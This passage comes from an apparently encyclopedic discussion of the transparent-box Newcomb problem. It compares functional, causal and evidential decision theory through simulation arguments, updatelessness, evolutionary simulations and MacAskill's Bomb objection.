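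Neal makes both arguments about an opaque box and doesn't extend them to a full box that the agent can see. He mentions transparent boxes only in passing. He notes that advocates of EDT and CDT widely favour taking both boxes, and he calls the set-up "not entirely coherent", partly because contrarian agents make every prediction wrong.

An agent doesn't need to be convinced that such simulations exist. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the prediction contains a conscious copy of itself, its credence in being that copy is at least about 0.5%, five times the threshold.

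Neal also thinks that accurate simulation makes FDT superfluous, because CDT then one-boxes too. He leaves open whether a model could be too accurate to count as statistics without being conscious. A predictor who reads a program's source code and proves what it will do seems to be such a case. The proof contains nobody who could wonder whether they are real, but according to FDT, the proof's conclusion still depends on the program's decision function.

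### Whether the simulated agent cares

The threshold assumes the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that the argument may fail if it doesn't. Neal thinks indifference would be bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is sure which one it is. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble them, would have no reason to care about their own future.

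Christiano thinks a selfish simulated copy would take the $1,000. His predictor follows the both-contents rule, puts $10,000 in B instead of $1,000,000, and may run one simulation for each possible content. Even if the copy were told all this, leaving the $1,000 could only benefit a different person outside the simulation, so it would do better to take the money in case its situation was real. An altruist who wants the money for a good cause doesn't mind who spends it, so might happily leave with nothing.

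With a million dollars in B and s = 50%, one-boxing is the better choice even if the agent values a dollar for the real agent only slightly more than a thousandth as much as a dollar for itself. An agent that doesn't care what the real agent gets has no causal reason to one-box.

One commenter on Christiano's essay argued that even this agent should one-box when it sees a full box, but the argument works only while the agent expects to two-box. If the predictor never errs, no real agent ever sees a full box and takes both, so an agent about to take both must be in the simulation, where the money is worthless. Once the agent expects to one-box, however, it is 50% likely to be real, and CDT tells it to take the extra $1,000.

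### Updatelessness as stable preferences

Christiano uses the problem to argue that most behaviour people call updateless is really a matter of keeping one's preferences stable. In his example, a bell has an even chance of ringing at 8 a.m. At 7, he cares equally about the Paul who will hear it and the Paul who won't. If he hears the bell, he would much rather the other Paul stub his toe than stub his own.

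Christiano changes the story to answer the natural objection that he has only learned which Paul is real. In the new version, someone copies him at 7 and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell. Before the copying, he knows there will be two of him and cares about both, but after the bell rings, the copy that heard it cares mostly about itself. He concludes that his preferences have changed, much like those of a creature that wants to create beauty on Monday and joy on Tuesday.

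Looking into the boxes similarly changes what the agent cares about. Before looking, it cares about each possible version of itself in proportion to that version's probability, but afterwards it cares only about versions that see what it sees. If it kept its earlier preferences, it could update its beliefs normally and still follow the plan it would have chosen before looking. On this account, an agent that takes both boxes isn't reasoning badly, and Christiano doubts that wanting stability gives it much of an argument for one-boxing.

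A commenter asked whether the earlier Paul should alter his own brain so that he keeps caring about both copies. Christiano said he would want to if it were easy enough. Another commenter thought that fixing a later self's values in advance looks a lot like brainwashing. Christiano agreed that people should generally respect their later selves' values, but he thought this case was unusually clear because the earlier values are already a reasonable compromise among the later versions.

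A third commenter pointed out that a policy of one-boxing makes the versions of the agent that see a full box more likely to exist, but no richer. The preferences that the agent keeps stable must therefore cover which versions of it exist, as well as how each one fares.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni rejects the demand for stability. On this view, the later self decides only the later act and should choose what is best from its own perspective. If the two selves together end up worse off, that results from the decisions of two agents, neither of whom fully controls the outcome.

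Stable preferences can replace updatelessness, but they can't make the prediction depend on the choice, so a CDT agent with them still two-boxes if the predictor used statistics. Christiano compares updateless agents with EDT agents, who can treat their act as evidence about the prediction in the versions they still care about. In the simulation argument, the simulated agent's act is a cause of the prediction.

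### Which game the simulation serves

An agent that thinks it may be in a simulation also has to consider what the simulation is for. A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined a predictor who runs the same simulation for an "anti-Newcomb" game, in which she fills the real box only if the agent would take the $1,000. In that game, a simulated agent would help the real one by two-boxing.

If the agent thinks the two games are equally likely, their effects roughly cancel, and it takes both boxes in case it is real. But a small difference in likelihood can change this. Suppose the agent is 50% likely to be real and 50% likely to be in one simulation or the other. One-boxing is then better if the stated game is more likely than the reverse one by about 0.05 percentage points. The predictor's description is some evidence for the stated game, but it is weaker evidence if the agent is simulated,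 because the predictor is then already deceiving it by showing it money that doesn't exist.

This concern grows as s shrinks. An agent with a 50% credence that it is in the stated simulation can probably ignore stranger simulations, but an agent that relies on a credence of 0.2% has to be confident that no simulation with the opposite purpose is about as likely.

### How to count the copies

The value of s also depends on how an agent should divide its credence among copies of itself, which philosophers dispute. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an opaque box and a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She flips a coin and, if it lands heads, decides at random whether to fill the box. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and follows the result.

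There is one agent if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. "Halfers" give tails a probability of 50% and split it equally between the two agents, which makes s one in four. "Thirders" give each of the three possible agents equal probability, which makes s one in three. Both values are hundreds of times the threshold. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin flip determines whether a woman wakes once or twice.

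The dispute matters if simulations are rare. Suppose the predictor simulates only a fraction t of agents and fills the box at random for the rest. Judged before the game, one-boxing is the better plan once t exceeds 0.1%. A thirder switches to one-boxing at this point, but a halfer switches only when t is almost 0.2%. Between those two thresholds, the halfer two-boxes even though it would have planned to one-box.

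Cooper and colleagues prove that this agreement between thirding and planning is general. If the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, a CDT agent that uses generalised thirding and expects to follow the best policy has no reason to depart from it. They extend the result to agents with several possible observations, so it applies to transparent boxes.

But the agent may have no reason to abandon a bad policy. Under the both-contents rule, a simulated copy that sees a full box gains nothing by one-boxing if it is sure it would two-box if the box were empty.

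Several simulations can cause similar trouble even with an opaque box. Neal considers a predictor who runs three and predicts whatever the majority choose. An agent sure that its other copies will one-box can't change the majority, so it would rather also take the $1,000 in case it is real. Neal's solution is to one-box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. An agent sure that its other copies will two-box can't change the majority either, so it two-boxes.

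### A driver who reads faces

The simulation argument gives a hitchhiker no reason to pay a driver who reads faces. The driver does not simulate the hitchhiker deciding at a cash machine whether to pay, so a hitchhiker who has reached town knows they are real. The ride is worth $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so CDT again recommends paying only if the hitchhiker's credence that they are simulated is above 1 in 1,000. That credence is close to zero, so under CDT the hitchhiker still refuses to pay.

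Arbital's hitchhiker predicts its own act while still in the desert, perhaps by imagining the cash machine, but it would still know that it was in the desert. Neal says that a simulated person who can tell that they are simulated should one-box while the real person two-boxes, which makes the prediction wrong. A hitchhiker who follows causal decision theory could likewise decide to pay while imagining the machine and then refuse in town.

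Cooper and colleagues extend the argument by suggesting that perhaps an agent should think it might *be* the prediction even if nobody is simulating it, as long as the prediction behaves as the agent does. If the driver is right 99% of the time, one version of their method gives an honest hitchhiker in town a credence of about 50% that it is itself the driver's judgement. Other versions give different credences but support the same policies, so it is hard to regard any of these numbers as the agent's real uncertainty about where it is. To calculate them, the agent must also know how the driver's judgement varies with the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues take this dependence as given and leave open whether it is causal. So without an actual simulation, a CDT agent that pays the driver relies on the kind of dependence that the simulation argument was meant to avoid.

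## Whether it is rational to leave visible money behind

Suppose an agent sees a full box, knows that the predictor followed the full-box rule, and is sure that it isn't in a simulation. It can leave with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or with $1,000,000 by taking only B. The case for taking only B rests on three claims:

- Anyone who knew about the problem before the prediction would bind themselves to one-box on a full box.
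- If it would have been rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform the act without being bound.
- Agents who act this way end up richer than agents who don't.

The conclusion follows from the first two claims. Almost nobody disputes the first, but many dispute the second. The third is the main reason people give for believing the second.

### Binding oneself and deciding

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that would otherwise take both boxes gains $979,010 on average by binding itself. Causal decision theorists accept this. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a LessWrong essay, describes two-boxing as the dominant view in decision theory, but adds that even its defenders would precommit to one-boxing if they could.

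Schwarz's undergraduates also relied on the value of commitment when they defended one-boxing with the money in full view. Schwarz accepts their reasoning for an agent that learns about the problem before the prediction. He concludes that a rational agent might end up one-boxing, but can't rationally *decide* to. He uses a sense of binding borrowed from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which binding yourself turns your later self into an automaton that is certain to carry out the plan. An agent that has bound itself leaves the $1,000 behind without deciding to, just as someone who puts a time lock on a safe doesn't decide at midnight to leave it shut.

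But an agent that first learns of the predictor when it sees the boxes has had no chance to commit in advance, so the argument has to rest on a commitment the agent *would* have made.

### Acting on a commitment nobody made

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a rational agent shouldn't need to bind itself in advance. Binding takes foresight and often costs money, and an FDT agent gets the benefit without it by doing what it would have wanted to commit to. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* adds that a CDT agent would pay to have fewer options, which is odd, since a rational agent should be able to ignore an option it doesn't want. Both points rest on the idea that if it is rational to choose a plan, it is rational to carry it out. Schwarz grants that this idea is intuitive, but discusses a case in which some forms of CDT violate it.

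Parfit rejected a similar inference, that an act is rational if it comes from a useful disposition, and Gauthier's defence of it required the agent to have actually made a plan earlier. Greene finds the same limitation in the work of Edward McClennen, whose "resolute chooser" resolves to follow the best plan and later does so. A resolute chooser who isn't warned about the prediction has no earlier resolution to act on, and so takes both boxes.

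Meacham's proposal avoids this by asking which strategy the agent would have chosen with its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence. Greene objects that for a causal decision theorist, the answer depends on the date. If the prediction takes place at noon on 1 July 2017, adopting a one-boxing strategy helps only before then, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know whether that time has passed. In the transparent problem, a probability of about 0.1% that the prediction is still to come would be enough to favour one-boxing, but Greene doubts there is any fact about what this probability should be. He suggests that FDT might solve the problem, because it relies on logical dependence instead of time.

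Schwarz raises a different objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He thinks that how you came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to what you should do in it. An FDT agent that sees a million dollars in box B considers what would be the case if FDT *recommended* taking both boxes, rather than what would happen if it took both. It concludes that B would probably be empty, even though it can see that B is full.

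When the FDT agent Fiona evaluates two-boxing on a full box, 99% of the weight falls on cases in which B is empty, where she can't perform the act she is evaluating. Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail, where refusing to pay looks good to an FDT agent mainly because of cases in which nobody blackmails it. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares obscure this by writing as if the agent would get a million if it took only B. In ordinary English, he says, someone who took only an empty box would get an empty box. He allows that when the predictor is very reliable, their claim also has a "backtracking" reading, on which a different act implies a different past. That is close to how Drescher understands the choice, but Schwarz thinks the ordinary reading is much more natural.

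If we suppose that a theory recommends a different choice, we may also have to suppose that other people who follow it act differently. In Schwarz's case Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells you to have children, and people who follow it lead worse lives than people who follow CDT.

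Several commenters on Schwarz's essay thought the case was unfair or impossible. One said that a CDT agent compares a good life with a bad one, while an FDT agent compares a bad life with no life at all, so the two don't face the same problem. Another argued that your father can't have faced exactly your choice unless his own existence also depended on it, which leads to a regress through all your ancestors. Schwarz replied that you need only have *reason to believe* that he faced the same choice. In the transparent problem, it is stipulated that the prediction depends on the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent doesn't have to work out how far the dependence extends. In Procreation, an FDT agent does have to work this out, and the theory's advice depends heavily on the answer.

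Another commenter suggested a version of the transparent problem with small sums, which Schwarz helped to restate. Alice pays Fred $20. Later she asks for $9 back, and convinces him that she paid him $20 instead of $10 only because she had worked out that FDT would require him to return the $9. Under FDT, returning the money leaves Fred with $11 and refusing leaves him with $10, so he should return it. The structure is the same as with the full box, but the money is already in Fred's wallet. The commenter suspected that one-boxing is attractive in the original story because the prize is huge and taking both boxes looks greedy. This might be true of people who would leave the $1,000 but wouldn't return the $9.

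Schwarz calls FDT's advice in such cases insane, but he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. This is why defenders of one-boxing appeal to results.

### Whether getting rich is a sign of rationality

Over 100 games, an agent with the conforming policy wins about $99 million, and one that always two-boxes wins about $1.1 million. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with this kind of comparison, asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

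Gibbard and Harper gave the standard reply, which Lewis quotes: if someone predicts behaviour well and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Two-boxers are poor because the predictor left them only $1,000 to take. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before the agent acts.

Greene thinks this reply is often misread. The predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whether or not one-boxing is rational. Greene thinks two-boxers should accept that rational agents end up worse off here, without softening the admission by saying that the problem rewards irrationality.

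The taunt originally supported EDT, whose followers get rich when B is opaque. It is still central to the theory's defence, and according to Schwarz it is the only argument for one-boxing that Arif Ahmed discusses at any length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, his book defending EDT. But when B is transparent, EDT agents take both boxes and average $11,000, just as CDT agents do. If being poor shows that CDT is wrong about opaque boxes, the same reasoning should show that EDT is wrong when B is transparent.

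An evidentialist can reply, as in XOR blackmail, that the only fair comparison is between people with the same evidence. This is consistent, and Greene describes an experiment that would support it. The experimenter records the average return from each act while holding fixed only what the act gives no evidence about. When B is opaque, its contents vary with the act, and one-boxers do better. When the agent can see the contents, they stay fixed, and two-boxers do better. But a causal decision theorist makes the same kind of reply about the opaque box, by comparing only people whose boxes have the same contents. The two sides then disagree about what to hold fixed, and total wealth no longer settles the dispute.

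Transparent boxes also weaken a defence that Lewis, a two-boxer, offered to evidentialists. He thought they could consistently refuse to learn anything from Gibbard and Harper's reply. As an illustration, he imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million if and only if he predicts a choice that EDT counts as irrational. When B is opaque, the story is contradictory, because the announcement makes the rewarded choice rational by EDT's standard. Lewis concluded that a predictor can't richly reward in advance what EDT counts as irrational unless the reward is a surprise, and he called the dispute a standoff.

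He didn't consider transparent boxes, where the contradiction disappears. Under EDT, it is irrational to leave the $1,000 beside a visible million, yet a predictor who follows the full-box rule gives the million to agents who would leave the $1,000. Anyone can foresee this before looking, so an evidentialist who takes both transparent boxes has to give the same reply as Gibbard and Harper.

Another argument for two-boxing is a particular problem for EDT. Suppose a friend has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to take both boxes, so you may as well do so without hearing from her. An EDT agent has to agree that she would give this advice, because it would take both boxes itself if it could see inside. Yet when it can't see inside, it takes only the opaque box. Greene observes that someone who one-boxes in both the opaque and transparent versions doesn't have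 this problem.

### Ways of keeping score

Schwarz denies that FDT agents clearly do better, even in the transparent problem. Anyone who sees a full box gets more by following CDT, and so does anyone who sees an empty one if the alternative is to leave the $1,000. FDT agents do better only if we also count which situations an agent is likely to face. One commenter objected that a perfect predictor never lets a CDT agent see a full box, so the cases in which CDT does better are impossible. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He thinks a better test of a theory is how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, though he says he can't prove this.

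Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* also looks for a fairer score. In its debate between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth over the long run, not having it. One simple way to measure the wealth an agent creates is to count how much more it leaves with than the least it could have taken from the boxes in front of it. Over 100 games, an agent that always two-boxes then creates $100,000, or $1,000 per game. A conforming agent creates only $1,000, in the one game where it finds B empty, although it leaves with about 90 times as much money overall. A one-boxer will reply that this score excludes the million, when the dispute is over whether the agent should get credit for it.

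Even if we count total wealth, the result depends on which problems an agent meets. Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the ordinary problem, but the predictor has put a million in the opaque box if and only if she expects that you would *two-box in Newcomb's problem*. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since nothing depends on what they do there. With 99% accuracy, the average winnings are:

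| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes in Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxes in Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $991,000 | $1,002,000 |

An agent that meets each problem once gets $1,000 more as a two-boxer. Someone could design a similar problem that penalizes agents that leave the $1,000 beside a visible million.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call Newcomb's Revenge unfair. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when agents have accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on what they do, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. The payoff in Newcomb's Revenge depends on a different dilemma. Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than the original, and he points out that each side can read "depends" in its own way. A causal decision theorist can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends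 on what is already in the box, which is not part of the agent's behaviour.

A commenter replied, more practically, that people decide every day whether to trust someone by judging their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, but hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy in some other situation. Schwarz answered that this may hold for agents who want only money or pleasure, but that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, and that these concerns can make cooperation the best choice under CDT too.

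### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene proposes to make success the standard and to treat decision theory as an experimental science that uses thought experiments. A decision theorist should vary something and measure how well agents do, just as a pharmacist varies the treatment and measures its effect on the disease. Greene thinks the dispute about Newcomb's problem is really about what to vary.

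One experiment varies the act once the agent is standing in front of the boxes, and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more, whether B is transparent or opaque. The other varies the decision theory an agent adopts before the prediction, and lets the predictor respond to it. Agents whose theory tells them to take only box B when they see it is full then usually get the million. Since both experiments measure ordinary causal effects, Greene thinks someone can favour one-boxing in full view while accepting the causal outlook behind CDT.

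He sets three conditions for a proper test:

- The agents' beliefs are accurate.
- They have unlimited capacity to think.
- The rewards don't depend on which theory an agent uses, except through what the theory leads it to do.

The last condition excludes a demon that kills everyone who follows CDT, for the same reason that a drug trial shouldn't count against a drug if someone poisoned the patients who took it. It allows Newcomb's Revenge, which rewards predicted two-boxing rather than the use of a particular theory. Greene can accept this because he doubts that any theory does best in every proper test.

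He tests theories because he thinks rationality shouldn't be a handicap. Lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, but he thinks that without those differences, the agents that tend to do best should be the rational ones. A two-boxer can accept the results of both experiments and still ask why the second bears on what to do now. A hospital might save the most lives by having surgeons complete a checklist every time, but it doesn't follow that completing it is the best act in the rare case where a surgeon knows that a patient will die if she stops to do so.

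Greene's approach also supports one-boxing in fewer cases than FDT does. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, adopting a theory can't affect what is in B, but an FDT agent would still leave the $1,000. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's own rationality.

### Letting the theories compete

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) tries to settle the question with a computer simulation. It starts with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every agent plays the transparent problem 100 times under the full-box rule. Box A holds 1,000 units, a full B holds 10,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Then 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with richer agents more likely to reproduce and poorer agents more likely to die. Another 0.1%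 switch to a type picked at random.

After 100 generations, FDT agents dominated the population. They took over so quickly that starting with only CDT agents made no difference to the population 200 generations later. This happened even though only about three agents switched type per generation, and only about half of those became FDT agents.

The speed is due to the difference in payoffs. An FDT agent averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 units per game, while a CDT agent averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. When the two types are equally common, FDT agents therefore produce about 90% of the offspring.

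A second set of runs used random prizes between 1 and 1,000,000 and a random accuracy p between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly dominated in three of the six runs. The lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. An FDT agent one-boxes on a full box only if

$$(2p-1) \times \text{High} \;>\; p \times \text{Low}$$

where High and Low are the two prizes. If the prizes are independent draws, this holds in about 61% of random games, so three runs out of six is no surprise. In the other games an FDT agent takes both boxes, earns exactly what a CDT agent earns, and has no advantage.

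The simulation can't show that FDT's reasoning is correct, because its agents don't reason about the boxes. The program makes FDT agents one-box whenever this pays better on average, makes CDT agents always two-box, and gives the predictor a fixed chance of being right about each. The average payoffs of the two types then determine the outcome. Agents that left the $1,000 behind out of superstition would have spread just as fast as FDT agents did in the first run. The simulation does show that where such predictors are common, selection can produce agents that leave visible money behind, and that a few of them can take over a population of two-boxers. Gibbard and Harper could accept all of this as a case of irrationality being richly rewarded over many generations.

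### Advice for a moment or a design for an agent

A two-boxer can grant that the conforming policy is best and still take both boxes, by treating the best policy and the best act as separate questions. On this view, which is associated with the philosopher William MacAskill, the kind of agent that does best under the full-box rule leaves the $1,000, but someone already facing a full box should take both. FDT and CDT would then only seem to disagree, because each answers a different question.

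Defenders of updatelessness can reply that the second question leaves out part of the problem. It treats a decision theory as a source of advice for one moment, given the agent's beliefs and available acts. Someone designing an agent also needs to know how the agent could come to be in that position. For a designer, a decision problem is like a computer program that takes a whole way of deciding as its input. The program for the full-box problem runs this input on "B is full" to get the prediction, uses the prediction to determine whether to fill the box, runs the input again on what the agent actually sees, and reports the winnings. Two-boxing on a full box is part of a design that averages $11,000.

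Describing problems this way also shows whether an agent's beliefs match the problem it is in. In the smoking lesion case, the agent believes that smokers are more likely than others to have the lesion. But if everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and smokers have the lesion as often as the general population. A CDT agent that knows this can't apply the statistics to itself. It seems unfair to give an agent false beliefs and then blame its decision theory for the result, so a designer may require the beliefs to be *calibrated*, meaning they match what happens when that agent is put into the problem.

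The transparent problem meets this requirement if the requirement covers only what agents actually observe. A CDT agent rarely sees a full box, but when it does, B is full. A stricter requirement would also cover the predictor's hypothetical question, in which the agent believes that B is full. For a CDT agent, that belief is usually false. To meet the stricter requirement, the agent can know no more than that B *appears* full and that it may itself be part of the prediction. A CDT agent then has the same reason to one-box as an agent that may be in a simulation, and it can update as usual. So calibration alone doesn't favour updatelessness. The case for updatelessness also depends on whether a predictor may ask about an agent that has no doubt about what it sees.

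David Lewis argued against requirements of this kind. He thought decision theory should also advise people who are less than ideally rational, especially those who don't know themselves well. A designer has little reason to build such flaws into an agent, but a person facing the boxes may well have them.

A two-boxer can still distinguish the two questions, since the program's averages rank designs and not acts. The reply therefore also has to argue that an agent is more than a series of unrelated moments. Its decisions normally serve a common purpose, and good advice shouldn't make them work against each other. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,010 to prevent itself from taking the extra $1,000. Once it sees the million, it would pay up to $1,000 to undo that restraint. A theory that recommends both payments makes the agent's decisions work against each other.

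How serious this is depends on what counts as a conflict. Under one test, a way of deciding fails if some other way would be better from the agent's point of view at every moment. Two-boxing passes, because an agent that sees the million would lose $1,000 by switching to one-boxing. It fails only if the agent keeps the preferences it had before looking, as in Christiano's account of updatelessness.

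A designer could also change what the agent cares about. Schwarz says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would use CDT and make the agent care about other people. It would cooperate with a twin out of concern for the twin, and with enough pride it would refuse to pay a blackmailer. It would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. One commenter objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy. The commenter compared thought experiments to the small tests that programmers run on their code, and argued that a correct theory should pass all of them, however unrealistic, and that only FDT does. Schwarz replied that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standards FDT fails every test in his essay, including the transparent boxes.

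## When the agent sees an empty box or a bomb

An agent that leaves $1,000 beside a full box still gets a million dollars. Its policy is harder to defend when the agent sees the outcome that the policy should have prevented, and following the policy would make things worse. This can happen with an empty box, or with the bomb in a case that MacAskill devised as an objection to FDT.

### Leaving $1,000 beside an empty box

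Under the full-box rule, the predictor considers only what the agent would do if box B were full, so an agent that finds B empty has no reason to leave the $1,000. An FDT agent therefore takes it, as CDT and EDT agents do. Planning to leave it would lower the agent's average winnings by $10.

Under the empty-box rule, the same plan is worth about $980,000 on average. It is worth about as much under the both-contents rule if the agent also one-boxes when B is full. An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 under both rules. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one such agent in a hundred finds B empty, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

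Informal debates can go wrong by switching rules partway through. Someone states the full-box rule, puts the agent in front of an empty box, and says that an updateless agent leaves the $1,000 because agents that would do so find B full. But under the full-box rule, the predictor decides whether to fill B based only on whether it predicts the agent would leave the $1,000 beside a full box. The argument works only under the other two rules. A defender of FDT who makes this mistake wrongly claims that one-boxing on an empty box leads to the million dollars, and a critic who accepts the claim ends up criticizing FDT for a choice it doesn't recommend. The opposite mistake is to assume that taking the $1,000 from beside an empty box is always harmless. Under the both-contents rule, an agent that plans to do this will find B empty 99% of the time.

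### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill (2019) presents a case called Bomb in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb that will go off if you take it, and you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to find out whether you would choose the Left or Right box. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and have a happy life ahead of you. You know that you will never meet another agent and that nobody will have predicted your actions in any later situation.

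Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100, since you can see that taking Left would kill you. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your decision function's output were "Left", the simulation's output would have been "Left" too. The predictor would then have put no bomb in the box, and you would keep your $100.

MacAskill also argues that FDT would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor could do better than chance knowing only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, without anything like a model of your algorithm. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT would two-box against such a predictor and defends this as correct. In Bomb, however, the predictor simulated you, so a defender of FDT can't deny that the prediction depends on your decision function.

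### What the simulated agent sees

Finding a bomb in Left corresponds to finding B empty, and taking Left anyway corresponds to leaving the $1,000. But MacAskill doesn't say which filling rule the predictor follows. He says she predicts whether you will choose Left or Right, which sounds like the actual-choice rule. That rule doesn't determine whether a sensible person, who pays to avoid a bomb but takes Left if it is empty, faces a bomb, because either prediction would come true.

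A predictor who runs a simulation has to show the simulated agent either a bomb or no bomb. If she shows it a bomb, she is following the equivalent of the empty-box rule, and if she shows it no bomb, the equivalent of the full-box rule. The table gives the average cost of two policies in each case, counting death as a loss of $1,000,000.

| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees no bomb |
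|---|---|---|
| Take Left whatever it contains | 10⁻¹⁸ dollars | 10⁻¹⁸ dollars |
| Pay for Right if Left has a bomb, otherwise take Left | About $100 | 10⁻²² dollars |

If the simulated agent sees no bomb, paying for Right on seeing a bomb is the better policy. Everyone takes Left when it is free and safe, so the predictor expects Left from everyone and plants a bomb only by mistake. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that an updateless agent then takes Right, so the objection disappears. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, always taking Left saves almost exactly $100 on average. The equivalent of the both-contents rule gives the same figures, since nobody would pay to avoid an empty Left.

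The note raises the same issue. In an example from *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, someone predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. Being right about that sum doesn't tell them what the calculator will show for a different one. Similarly, if the simulated agent saw a bomb but no note, the predictor learned only what you do in that situation, not what you do when you see both. An FDT agent who sees both could then safely pay the $100. So FDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent saw both the bomb and the note, which the rest of this discussion assumes.

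Even then, FDT takes Left only because the predictor is so accurate. With death valued at $1,000,000, the policy of taking Left is better only if her error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. If she were right 99% of the time, that policy would cost $10,000 on average and paying would cost $99, so an FDT agent would pay. Because the agent risks $1,000,000 to save $100, the predictor in Bomb must be far more accurate than the one in the transparent Newcomb problem, where barely better than a coin flip is enough.

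### The objection from a guaranteed better outcome

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. You don't need a theory of expected utility to make that choice. To the possible reply that nobody should be completely certain of any fact about the world, he answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same objection.

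FDT already violates this principle when it leaves $1,000 beside a full box. In Bomb, the agent dies as a result of the violation, and MacAskill considers this advice much less plausible than even the worst advice that EDT or CDT gives. Schwarz has a similar case with a smaller payment, in which a single payment of $1 would stop a blackmailer from revealing something that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in such a situation again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid it.

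A defender of FDT can answer that Guaranteed Payoffs isn't neutral, because to say what each act would bring you, we have to decide what to hold fixed while imagining it. Soares makes a similar point in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent who complains that in certain problems an agent can't give the best response to its own beliefs. Soares objects that "best response" already assumes an answer to what would follow from each response, and that this is what the theories disagree about.

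This shows that FDT's supporters don't have to accept the principle as MacAskill applies it. But it doesn't make FDT's advice much easier to accept, because both sides agree that if the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes and you take Left, you will burn.

### How rarely it happens

The most common reply is that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* counts 999,999,999,999,999,999,999,999 cases in which such a person survives for free, against one in which they die. It quotes a commenter who compares MacAskill's objection to mocking plane crash victims for boarding, when we should judge that choice by what they knew at the time.

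The comparison supports the policy of taking Left. Anyone who crosses a road to save $100 accepts a far greater risk than one in a trillion trillion. A CDT agent that heard about the problem before the prediction would pay almost $100 to commit itself to taking Left. But the passengers didn't know their plane would crash. You can see the bomb, so you are more like a passenger who sees before take-off that the engines are on fire and can still get off for $100.

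In the comments on the *Defense*, a supporter of updateless theories argues that whether the scenario is real depends on your policy. If you would take Left, the scenario is almost certainly something that only the predictor imagined. The supporter compares an agent to a program that returns 0 or 1 for any text it receives. The program has a definite output for "green sky" even if the sky never turns green, and in the same way, we can ask what you would do on seeing a bomb without assuming that you ever see one. An opponent answers that whatever you are looking at is real. If something has to be wrong, the opponent says, it is more likely to be the story about the predictor, because you can see the bomb but have only heard that she errs once in a trillion trillion predictions.

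Suppose that, before looking, you share the opponent's doubt and think the predictor may have simply tossed a coin. If you give this a probability above about 1 in 5,000, paying the $100 is the better policy even for an updateless agent, because a coin toss would leave a bomb in Left half the time. Almost any real person would have at least this much doubt about such a predictor, and so should pay under FDT.

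If you trust the predictor much more, and give the coin toss a probability of one in a billion, taking Left is the better policy. But if you are sure that you would take Left and you find a bomb there, you should conclude that she almost certainly tossed a coin. The chance that she was as reliable as you thought and made a mistake is now about 2 in a quadrillion. So if you stick to your policy, you burn to death because of a belief about the predictor that you no longer have any reason to hold. An updateless agent takes Left anyway, because it chose its policy using its earlier beliefs.

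### Which outcomes count

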